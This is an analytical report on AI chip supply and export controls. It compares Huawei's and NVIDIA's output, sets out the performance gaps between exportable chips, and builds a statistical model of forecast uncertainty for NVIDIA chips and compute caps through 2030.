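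Huawei's later targets require more silicon in each package because SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%. The 970 was meant to be four times as fast as the 950, so Huawei would need about another 3.3-fold gain, mainly from larger dies or more of them. Even so, Cooter (2026) reports in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* that the next chip is due nine months earlier than previously planned.

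Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes vary more than estimates of their speed. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, people familiar with Huawei's plans estimated 300,000 to 400,000, and NVIDIA told the government to expect 1 million sales, according to The Wire China. NVIDIA had a reason to give a high number because it was arguing for permission to compete with Huawei in China. But Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000, the same number McGuire had used for a deliberately aggressive scenario.

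For 2026, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 1 million chips in his central case and 2 million in his aggressive case. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, equal to about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as NVIDIA. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure reaches 6%.

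McGuire's aggressive case also gave Huawei 4% in 2026, although it used higher output for both Huawei and NVIDIA. Two million Huawei chips, split equally between the 910C and the 950, equal about 1.27 million H100s. McGuire assumed that NVIDIA would make 6.75 million chips. If 80% were B300s and 20% were Rubins, they would equal about 31 million H100s. Huawei's output is 44% higher than Epoch AI's estimate and NVIDIA's is 35% higher, so the errors nearly cancel in the share, though they would not in a projection of how many AI models China could train.

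The Rubin assumption was too optimistic for 2026. It implied sales of 1.35 million Rubin chips (20% of 6.75 million), but NVIDIA probably sold fewer than 300,000 in Rubin's first quarter of volume shipments.

Memory is now Huawei's main constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and expects that processor die production will no longer limit Huawei. High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer because US rules restrict its export and China produces little of its own. Huawei avoids the shortage in the 950PR by using slower memory, which suits reading prompts better than generating text.

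Epoch AI's estimates for 2028 show where NVIDIA's roadmap enters such a calculation:

**Huawei's output ÷ NVIDIA's output = 1 ÷ (memory gap × gap in compute per gigabyte)**

NVIDIA would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips would deliver nine times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's. Huawei's compute output would therefore be 1/99, or about 1%, of NVIDIA's. The factor of nine depends on chips NVIDIA has not released. If it turned out to be 4.5, the 1% figure would double to 2%. Smuggling could change the result more. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would have 11 times as much in total and could reach 11% of NVIDIA's output.

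### The gap between the best and the exportable chip

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared NVIDIA's best chip with the best one it could export to restricted countries. They found a gap of 23.6 times under the 2025 rules, which fell to 3.54 times when the US government agreed to allow the H200. Both ratios follow from TPP:

**56,000 ÷ 2,368 = 23.6 (B300 and H20)**

**56,000 ÷ 15,832 = 3.54 (B300 and H200)**

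They found the same 3.54-fold gap under the original 2022 rules. Those rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and connection speed, so NVIDIA could sell China the H800, which had slower connections but the same processing performance as the H100.

Rubin more than doubles both gaps in TPP and almost quadruples them in 8-bit performance. The TPP increase is smaller because the B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic had already inflated its TPP.

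| Comparison | Gap in TPP | Gap in 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| B300 and H20 | 23.6 times | 15 times |
| B300 and H200 | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Rubin and H20 | 59 times | 59 times |
| Rubin and H200 | 8.8 times | 8.8 times |

As long as the H200 remains the best exportable chip, the gap in TPP equals the number of H100-equivalents in NVIDIA's newest chip, because the H200 and H100 have the same TPP. Any error in forecasting the newest chip's TPP therefore produces the same percentage error in the gap. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, but it has grown from 1.7 times with the B300 to 4.6 times with Rubin.

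The calculation assumes that countries under export controls cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. But Chinese buyers could already get the 910C, which has five times the H20's TPP, so China's disadvantage under the 2025 rules was closer to 4.7 times than 23.6, at least for buyers who could get a 910C. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that such gaps last, citing Britain's failed attempt to stop its textile machinery from spreading during the Industrial Revolution.

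The gap is smaller per dollar. With the H20 as the best exportable chip, an American buyer got 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as a Chinese buyer. With the H200, the ratio fell to 2.57.

### The Institute for Progress scenarios

IFP based its scenarios on spending, estimating how many H200s Chinese companies would buy if the US government set no limit and how much American chip production those sales would displace. With unrestricted H200 sales, the American lead in compute from chips made in 2026 fell from 21:1 to between 4.0:1 and 1.3:1 at 8-bit precision, and from 49:1 to between 6.7:1 and 2.1:1 at 4-bit precision.

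These ranges cover different levels of Chinese demand. IFP estimated that an H200 training cluster delivers 70% as much 8-bit compute per dollar as a B300 cluster, but only 20% as much if the B300s can use 4-bit arithmetic. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in subsidies. For the US, it assumed that NVIDIA's 2026 chips would be Blackwells, plus Rubins if those arrived on schedule late in the year.

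Rubin arrived on time, but the unrestricted sales did not happen. The US government set a volume limit, and Chinese companies bought far fewer chips than the limit allowed. Epoch AI's production estimates, which put NVIDIA's 2026 output at 26 times Huawei's, show the effect of sales volume. Adding 100,000 H200s to China's side lowers the ratio to about 23.5, and adding the 3 million that McGuire used in his H200 scenario lowers it to 5.9.

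IFP's baseline is also too favourable to the United States because it excludes smuggling. Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the upper end exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

Extending the scenarios beyond 2026 would require a new price comparison. If H200s cost $25,000 to $35,000 and Rubin racks cost $5 million to $7 million, an H200 provides about 22% to 44% as much 8-bit speed per dollar as Rubin. Even this range overstates the H200's relative value, because the rack price includes processors and networking that an H200 buyer must buy separately. The same Chinese budget would therefore erode the American lead less than IFP's 70% implies.

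### Projections from growth rates

Some projections do not name future chips. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity*, started from data on AI supercomputers in which China had 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 15% of the world total, and the United States had 75%. He expected little growth in China's capacity by 2027 if export controls stayed the same. If the United States kept its chip controls but made it easier for Chinese companies to rent computing power, he expected the capacity they use to grow 65% a year, to 3.135 × 10²⁰.

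That result includes only one year of growth, since 1.9 × 1.65 = 3.135. Two years, from 2025 to 2027, would give 5.2 × 10²⁰, which is 65% more. The projection accounts for NVIDIA's roadmap only through the growth rate, so it can't be updated when a chip is late or slower than planned.

The starting point of 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, equal to about 190,000 H100s, is much too low for a national total because the data covered only a fraction of existing chips. The smuggling estimate that Feith cites implies China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Huawei's 2026 output all stays in China, it will add about 44% to that stock in one year, before counting any imports. The forecast of little growth under existing controls already looks wrong.

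The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year and their performance 1.35-fold. Together these would multiply the world's AI compute by about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, the total would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 15 million Epoch AI counted. Epoch AI later measured growth of 2.6-fold in a year, so the forecast's growth rate may prove too low.

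Its author expected Rubin to be about twice as fast as Blackwell for the same area of silicon and to come into use in early 2027. The date was close, but his speed estimate was too high at 16 bits, where Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, and much too low by TPP, where the gain is 3.5-fold. Later reports about Rubin Ultra did not undermine the forecast, because he wrote it before he knew of NVIDIA's plans for that chip.

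The scenario also had a leading company training a model with about 10²⁸ operations at 16 bits by late 2026. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 1.2 million GB200s, or 720,000 Rubins, running for 100 days. Rubin began shipping in volume too late for such a run. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so this part of the forecast is hard to check.

### More chips instead of better chips

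Critics of chip-to-chip ratios argue that developers train models on clusters, so a buyer with weaker chips can use more of them. IFP makes this point about the H200, estimating that a Chinese company could match the 8-bit performance of an American B300 training cluster for about 50% more money, even though each B300 is more than twice as fast.

Huawei's strategy is to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and has a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 4.6 million, compared with 2.9 million for an NVIDIA rack of 72 GB200s. White House officials reportedly concluded that the two systems performed equally well, and this influenced the decision to allow H200 sales. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would link 8,192 Ascend 950s and have about 6.5 times the TPP of a Rubin rack.

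Price comparisons also support the critics. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 has 6.75 times the 4-bit speed of the 950DT but only 3.4 times the speed per dollar, assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. China had been catching up on bandwidth, with growth of about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

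Linking more chips works well only if they can exchange information quickly enough, according to AsiaOne. Weaker software can also reduce performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivered about 60% of the H100's performance, although its TPP is 76% of the H100's.

McGuire largely accepts that Huawei can link its chips effectively. In the ChinaTalk interview, he assumed it could do so without any loss and argued that the real limit is how many chips it can make. The House Select Committee on China (2025) made the same argument in a letter about the H200 decision, noting that CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as NVIDIA's rack. Under McGuire's aggressive production assumptions, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while NVIDIA would make almost 300,000 racks. If all of those were Rubin racks, the 600 SuperPoDs would match only about 3,900 of them.

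Huawei itself acknowledged in September 2026 that its supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

This reply holds even if the chip ratio was badly wrong. McGuire calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match NVIDIA in 2027, assuming NVIDIA made 7 to 8 million chips, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If the ratio is 4.4, as it would be with a two-die Rubin Ultra and the Ascend 960PR, Huawei would need about 33 million, which is still 22 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production. A smaller Rubin Ultra also needs less memory, so NVIDIA might make more of them. If it made twice as many, Huawei would need about 66 million.

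Limits on domestic production matter less when a country can import chips or rent them abroad. McGuire's 3 million H200s would have more than three times the TPP of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. In that case NVIDIA supplies the extra chips, and export rules, budgets and electricity determine how many a Chinese company can use.

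## How the errors combine in a projection to 2030

A forecast of NVIDIA's newest chip in late 2030 can go wrong because performance grows faster or slower than expected, the chip ships early or late, or that generation is unusually strong or weak. These errors partly offset each other, so adding up the worst cases exaggerates the uncertainty. The illustrative model below combines them, using judgements based on the growth rates and delays described earlier as inputs.

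### The model

The model uses natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

**ln P = ln P₀ + g(T − D) + e**

P₀ is the performance of today's newest chip, Rubin, and P is the performance of the newest chip T years later. g is the yearly growth rate in logarithms, D is the delay in years, and e is the amount by which a generation falls above or below the trend.

The model uses a 90% range for growth of 36% to 62.3% a year, the estimates for 16-bit speed across many makers' AI chips and across all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The range leaves out the higher estimate of 68.7% for each year's best NVIDIA chips because the 16-bit speed of the top chips has grown more slowly recently, by about 42% a year from the H100 to Rubin. The logarithms of 1.36 and 1.623 are 0.307 and 0.484, so g is their midpoint, 0.396, or about 49% a year. Half the distance between the logarithms is 0.088.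 A 90% range in a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the standard deviation of the growth rate, σg, is 0.088 ÷ 1.645 = 0.0537.

The standard deviation of the delay, σD, is half a year. The scatter of single generations, σs, is 0.25, so a typical chip lands about 28% above the trend or 22% below it. If the three errors are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

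**Variance of ln P ≈ T²σg² + g²σD² + σs²**

An error in the growth rate recurs every year, so after T years it is T times as large. A delay removes the growth that would have happened during it. The newest generation's scatter around the trend enters the projection only once.

| Source of error | Variance after four years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 4² × 0.0537² = 0.046 | 31% |
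| Arrival date | 0.396² × 0.5² = 0.039 | 26% |
| Strength of one generation | 0.25² = 0.063 | 42% |
| **Total** | **0.148** | |

The central forecast for late 2030 is e^(4 × 0.396), or 4.9 times Rubin's performance. The standard deviation of log performance is the square root of 0.148, or 0.385, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 0.633. Since e^0.633 is 1.88, the 90% range runs from 4.9 ÷ 1.88 to 4.9 × 1.88, or 2.6 to 9.2 times Rubin's performance.

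Rubin equals 8.8 H100s by TPP, so the 2030 chip would equal 43, with a range of 23 to 81. By 16-bit performance, Rubin equals four H100s and the 2030 chip would equal about 20, with a range of 10 to 37. The choice of unit therefore shifts the forecast by a factor of more than two, and the model's range does not account for this shift.

The growth range also fits 16-bit speed better than it fits TPP. At TPP's recent rate of 72% a year, the 2030 chip would equal about 78 H100s, near the top of the range. A forecaster who expects NVIDIA to keep favouring short number formats should use a higher g.

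### Which error matters at which horizon

The delay and scatter terms stay the same however far ahead the forecast looks, while the growth term rises with the square of the horizon. Growth-rate uncertainty overtakes timing uncertainty when Tσg equals gσD:

**T = gσD ÷ σg = 0.396 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0537 = 3.7 years**

| Years ahead | Central multiple | 90% range | Growth rate | Arrival date | Strength of one generation |
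|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9–2.5 | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.3–3.8 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 2.6–9.2 | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| 6 | 10.8 | 5.1–22.7 | 51% | 19% | 30% |

In a projection to 2028, better information about launch dates helps more than a more precise estimate of the growth rate. By late 2030 the two matter about equally, and after that the growth rate matters more. Until about 4.7 years ahead, the scatter of individual chip generations around the trend adds more error than either, so the most useful information about 2030 may be the design of the chip on sale then.

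The crossover depends heavily on σD. None of NVIDIA's main AI chips since 2020 has shipped more than about three months late, so a σD of half a year may be too high. With a σD of three months, the growth error would overtake the timing error after 1.8 years. But the delay term describes a one-time slip. If NVIDIA started taking two and a half years to release each generation, the error would grow every year and belong in the growth term.

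The model is unreliable for short forecasts because its normal distribution allows chips to arrive early as easily as late and lets performance fall. The range for one year ahead, for example, starts below 1, even though NVIDIA could keep selling Rubin.

### Correlated errors and cancelled products

In the basic model, a late chip is no more likely than others to be weak. In practice, an ambitious design can make a chip both late and weak. A correlation ρ between lateness and weakness adds the term 2ρgσDσs to the variance. With ρ at 0.5, the range widens to 2.3–10.1.

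The reported switch to a two-die Rubin Ultra shows that the correlation could also be negative. If the smaller chip ships in 2027 as planned, NVIDIA will have given up performance to keep to its schedule. If it did this regularly, its weaker chips would arrive on time and its stronger ones late. With ρ at −0.5, the range for 2030 narrows to 2.9–8.2.

The rack for Rubin Ultra fits the first pattern better. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, notes that the delay would leave NVIDIA without a proven way to link more Rubin Ultras than its current rack holds. A forecaster might therefore choose a negative correlation when projecting rated performance and a positive one when projecting large connected systems.

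A cancelled product is a different problem, because one decision can halve a chip's expected performance. If there is a 10% chance that the 2030 chip will be half as fast as it would otherwise be, the central forecast falls only from 4.9 to 4.6, but the bottom of the 90% range falls from 2.6 to 2.1, and the 1st percentile falls from 2.0 to 1.5. This is called a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than in a normal distribution.

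In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used only the data available at past dates to make more than 6,000 cost forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared these with actual costs and found little evidence of fat tails in the forecast errors. However, one failed product matters less to the cost of a whole technology than to the effect of a quota on the number of NVIDIA packages, which depends on one company's products.

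Farmer and Lafond's results are a stronger challenge to the basic model's treatment of scatter, in which a weak generation has no effect on the next. They got better forecasts by assuming that every surprise carries over into later years. Under this assumption, the squared error has one part that grows with T, from accumulating surprises, and another that grows with T², from the error in the growth rate. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this predicted, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad ones.

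Transistor costs varied around their trend by 0.24 a year in logarithms, the least of the four kinds of hardware in the study. Replacing the model's delay and scatter terms with four years of this variation gives a variance of 4 × 0.24² + 0.046 = 0.277 and a range of 2.1–11.6. Doubling the squared error widens the range to 1.4–16.6. The comparison is rough because it applies variation in transistor costs to chip speed.

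| Version of the model | Central multiple | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 4.9 | 2.6–9.2 |
| Late chips tend to be weak (ρ = 0.5) | 4.9 | 2.3–10.1 |
| Weak chips tend to be on time (ρ = −0.5) | 4.9 | 2.9–8.2 |
| 10% chance that the chip is half as fast | 4.6 | 2.1–9.0 |
| Scatter of 0.43 instead of 0.25 | 4.9 | 2.1–11.5 |
| Surprises accumulate, as with transistor costs | 4.9 | 2.1–11.6 |
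| The same, with squared errors doubled | 4.9 | 1.4–16.6 |

The scatter of 0.43 comes from the fit to NVIDIA's best chips of each year since 2007 and is probably too high for this model, because it includes the arrival of tensor cores and some of the variation in launch dates. The three two-year steps from the A100 to Rubin varied by about 0.27 in TPP, which supports a lower value, though three steps are very little data. The basic range of 2.6–9.2 is a reasonable starting point, but most of the alternatives are wider.

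### Three caps in 2030

This comparison assumes that each cap lets a country buy 100,000 Rubins, or 884,000 H100-equivalents, in late 2026. One cap fixes the total at 14 billion TPP a year, another fixes the number of packages at 100,000, and the third fixes the country's purchases at 5% of American purchases. The comparison also assumes that American buyers take two million of the newest packages each year and that nobody buys older models. The table shows purchases in 2030, with 90% ranges in brackets.

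| Cap | Compute allowed, millions of H100-equivalents | Share of American purchases | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed TPP total | 0.88 | 1.0% (0.5–1.9%) | 20,500 (10,900–38,600) |
| Fixed number | 4.3 (2.3–8.1) | 5% | 100,000 |
| Fixed share | 4.3 (2.3–8.1) | 5% | 100,000 |

Under the fixed total, uncertainty about chip speed affects the number of chips and the country's compute relative to America's, but not its absolute compute. Under the other two caps, it affects only absolute compute. Those two caps give the same results here because American buyers take the same number of chips every year.

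That assumption is unrealistic. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If each chip improves by 49% a year, the number of chips sold must grow about 1.7-fold a year, or eightfold over four years. If American purchases grew at that rate, the country's share under the fixed number would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. The fixed share would allow about 800,000 packages and 35 million H100-equivalents.

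Forecasts of total compute are also uncertain. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives an Epoch AI estimate that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer 2.5-fold rate is below that interval, though it covers a different period and measures sales rather than total capacity. The choice of data still matters, because over four years 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 119 and 2.5-fold growth by 39.

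The width of that interval gives a rough standard deviation of 0.13 a year in logarithms, or 0.51 after four years. This makes the number of chips Americans buy uncertain by a factor of 2.3 either way. Under the fixed share, the 35 million H100-equivalents would then range from about 12 million to 98 million. Under the fixed number, the country's absolute compute would still range from 2.3 million to 8.1 million H100-equivalents, but its share of American purchases could range from 0.3% to 1.4%.

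These ranges may overstate the effect of NVIDIA's roadmap on a share cap. NVIDIA chips provide just over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to the January summary. If they were twice as fast as expected and other companies' chips were not, total compute would rise by about 60% rather than double. However, errors in projections for other companies' chips are unlikely to be fully independent of errors in projections for NVIDIA's, because many of these companies rely on the same memory suppliers and on TSMC.

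Projecting compute under a share cap also requires an estimate of China's present share, which is uncertain. *Epoch AI's Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. From customs records, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. China therefore has roughly 7% or 14% as much compute as the United States, depending on which estimate is used for China. A cap at 10% of US compute would leave room for imports only under the lower estimate.

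The range is proportionally narrower for a country's installed stock than for one year's purchases, because the Rubins in the stock have a known speed and strong generations partly offset weak ones. If a country buys 100,000 of the newest packages each year from 2026 to 2030 and retires none, its stock from those purchases will be about 11 million H100-equivalents, with a range of roughly 7 million to 18 million. That is a factor of 1.6 either way, compared with 1.9 for the 2030 chips alone.

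### Volumes, utilisation and enforcement

The useful compute a country has can differ greatly from the compute it is permitted. The country may not use its full allowance, its chips may spend much of their time waiting for data, and smugglers may bring in extra chips. The effect of each factor can be expressed as a variance and compared with the variance from chip performance.

Imports can fall far short of a cap. By October 2026, China's H200 purchases had probably reached only 8–15% of the volume limit. Production was also unsteady. NVIDIA had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March, according to IFP, when it reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's approval and moved capacity to Rubin. Later that month, Huang said production would restart. A 90% range of 20% to 100% for the share of its allowance that a country uses is therefore not extreme, and it has a log variance of 0.24.

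For training, the ranking uses an assumed utilisation range of 25% to 45%, which gives a variance of 0.03. The uncertainty is much larger for running AI agents. Over four years, agent capacity might grow only as fast as rated compute or, if last year's gap between them continued, about ten times as much. Treating those two outcomes as the ends of a 90% range gives a variance of 0.48, the largest in the ranking.

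Enforcement is harder to measure because successful smuggling leaves little evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It assumes that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of diverted compute. Dividing the alleged total by those rates gives a range of about 375,000 to 3 million H100-equivalents, before any correction for false allegations or chips that never reached China. After these and other adjustments, the 90% interval for diverted compute is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

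Smuggled chips add to a country's other compute instead of multiplying it. On the median estimate, they made up about a third of China's compute, so doubling them would raise the total by a third. The interval for smuggled chips has a standard deviation of 0.52 in logarithms. Multiplying that by one-third gives a standard deviation of 0.17 for their contribution to the error in total compute, or a variance of 0.03.

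The table ranks the variances for useful training compute in 2030. Dashes mark uncertainties that do not affect absolute compute under a given cap.

| Source of uncertainty | Fixed total | Fixed number | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips Americans buy | – | – | 0.26 |
| Share of the allowance used | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chip performance | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Utilisation in training | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
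| Smuggling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | **0.30** | **0.45** | **0.71** |
| **90% range, either way** | **2.5 times** | **3.0 times** | **4.0 times** |

Chip performance is the second-largest source of error under a fixed number of chips and the third-largest under a fixed share. Perfect knowledge of NVIDIA's roadmap would narrow the projection's range under a fixed number only from a factor of 3.0 to 2.5. If a country always used its full allowance, chip performance would account for about 70% of the remaining variance, so the roadmap would be the main thing to forecast.

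Errors in the data on current stocks are small by comparison. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an accounting mistake that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5%.

### Why multiplying best cases misleads

Forecasters often build a high scenario by setting every input to its best value. In the basic model, this means choosing the fastest growth, the earliest arrival and the strongest generation from their separate 90% ranges. The 2030 chip would then be 14.5 times as fast as Rubin, compared with 9.2 times at the top of the combined range. If the inputs are independent, the chance of a chip that fast is only about one in 440. Setting every input to its worst value gives a chip 1.6 times as fast as Rubin, and the chance of a slower one is also about one in 440.

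The problem grows as forecasters add more inputs. For useful compute under the fixed number, the highest and lowest scenarios would each differ from the central estimate by a factor of about 12, while the correct 90% range is a factor of three either way. The chance of exceeding the high scenario is about one in 9,000, although a reader might take that scenario for an ordinary optimistic case.

Treating every input as independent can cause the opposite problem, making the projection look too certain. Epoch AI encountered this when it estimated chip smuggling with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each input to produce a range of outcomes. It first drew volumes separately for three periods of 2025, so high and low values cancelled out and the range for the year's total was too narrow. It corrected this by adding a random shock that affected all three periods.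 A model of chip generations needs a similar shared shock if one problem, such as a memory shortage, could affect several generations.

Multiplying uncertain inputs also stretches the upper end of a range more than the lower end. The basic range extends 2.3 below the central multiple of 4.9 but 4.3 above it, so the average outcome is 5.2, higher than the median. With the wider uncertainty under the fixed number, the average is about 25% above the median. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because, unlike the average, it does not depend on the estimated variance.

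### Reporting and updating a range

A useful forecast includes the median, the 90% range, the unit, the starting chip and the date on which a new chip counts as available. Readers can check "43 H100-equivalents by TPP per package in late 2030, with a 90% range of 23 to 81" much more easily than "a fivefold improvement". If the forecast also includes g, σg, σD and σs, readers can replace any input they disagree with.

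Agreement between two forecasts is weak evidence for narrowing the range. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on total production. Both were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated Chinese compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents from demand, close to a colleague's estimate of 2.7 million from supply. It warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to match.

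When a roadmap changes, the forecaster has to decide which inputs it affects. If they give the two-die Rubin Ultra a 75% chance and the four-die version 25%, the average TPP is 175,000. Neither chip would have that TPP, so it is better to report 140,000 and 280,000 with their probabilities. The roadmap change has little effect on the 2030 forecast unless that forecast also depends on four-die packages.

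A new chip's measured speed should change the growth rate only slightly. Suppose Feynman arrives on time in late 2028 with 1.3 times Rubin's performance, when the model predicted 2.2. In logarithms, the shortfall is 0.53. Growth-rate error causes only part of a typical miss, so the standard correction is:

**Change in g = −shortfall × Tσg² ÷ variance = −0.53 × 2 × 0.0537² ÷ 0.113 = −0.027**

Expected growth falls from 49% to about 45% a year. The effect on the 2030 projection depends on why Feynman was weak. If the next generation makes up the shortfall, the 2030 chip would be about 4.4 times as fast as Rubin. If the weakness carries over to every later chip, it would be only 2.7 times as fast. A forecaster would need to find out whether the problem was specific to Feynman, as a faulty mask would be, or would also limit its successor.

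Company statements should usually change a forecast less than measured speeds do. Suppose a forecaster puts a 70% chance on NVIDIA having cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra, and NVIDIA then says its roadmap is intact. If NVIDIA were 95% likely to say this when nothing had changed and 80% likely to say it after cancelling the chip, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of cancellation only to 66%. Demonstrations can be weak evidence too. The report of Kyber's delay came three months after Huang showed the rack on stage, according to *The News International's Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026).

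Sales figures can also mislead if they cover different periods. In October 2025 NVIDIA expected $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin orders for 2025 and 2026, according to IFP. The following March, Huang expected sales of at least $1 trillion, but that figure ran through 2027. Part of the increase came from the extra year, so a forecaster should not double the expected number of chips.

Growth can also slow temporarily between chip generations. In October 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that growth in new compute was slowing, but the change was not statistically significant. NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, and Rubin then brought in $20 billion in the next quarter. A forecaster who had lowered their long-term growth forecast in October might have had to raise it a month later.
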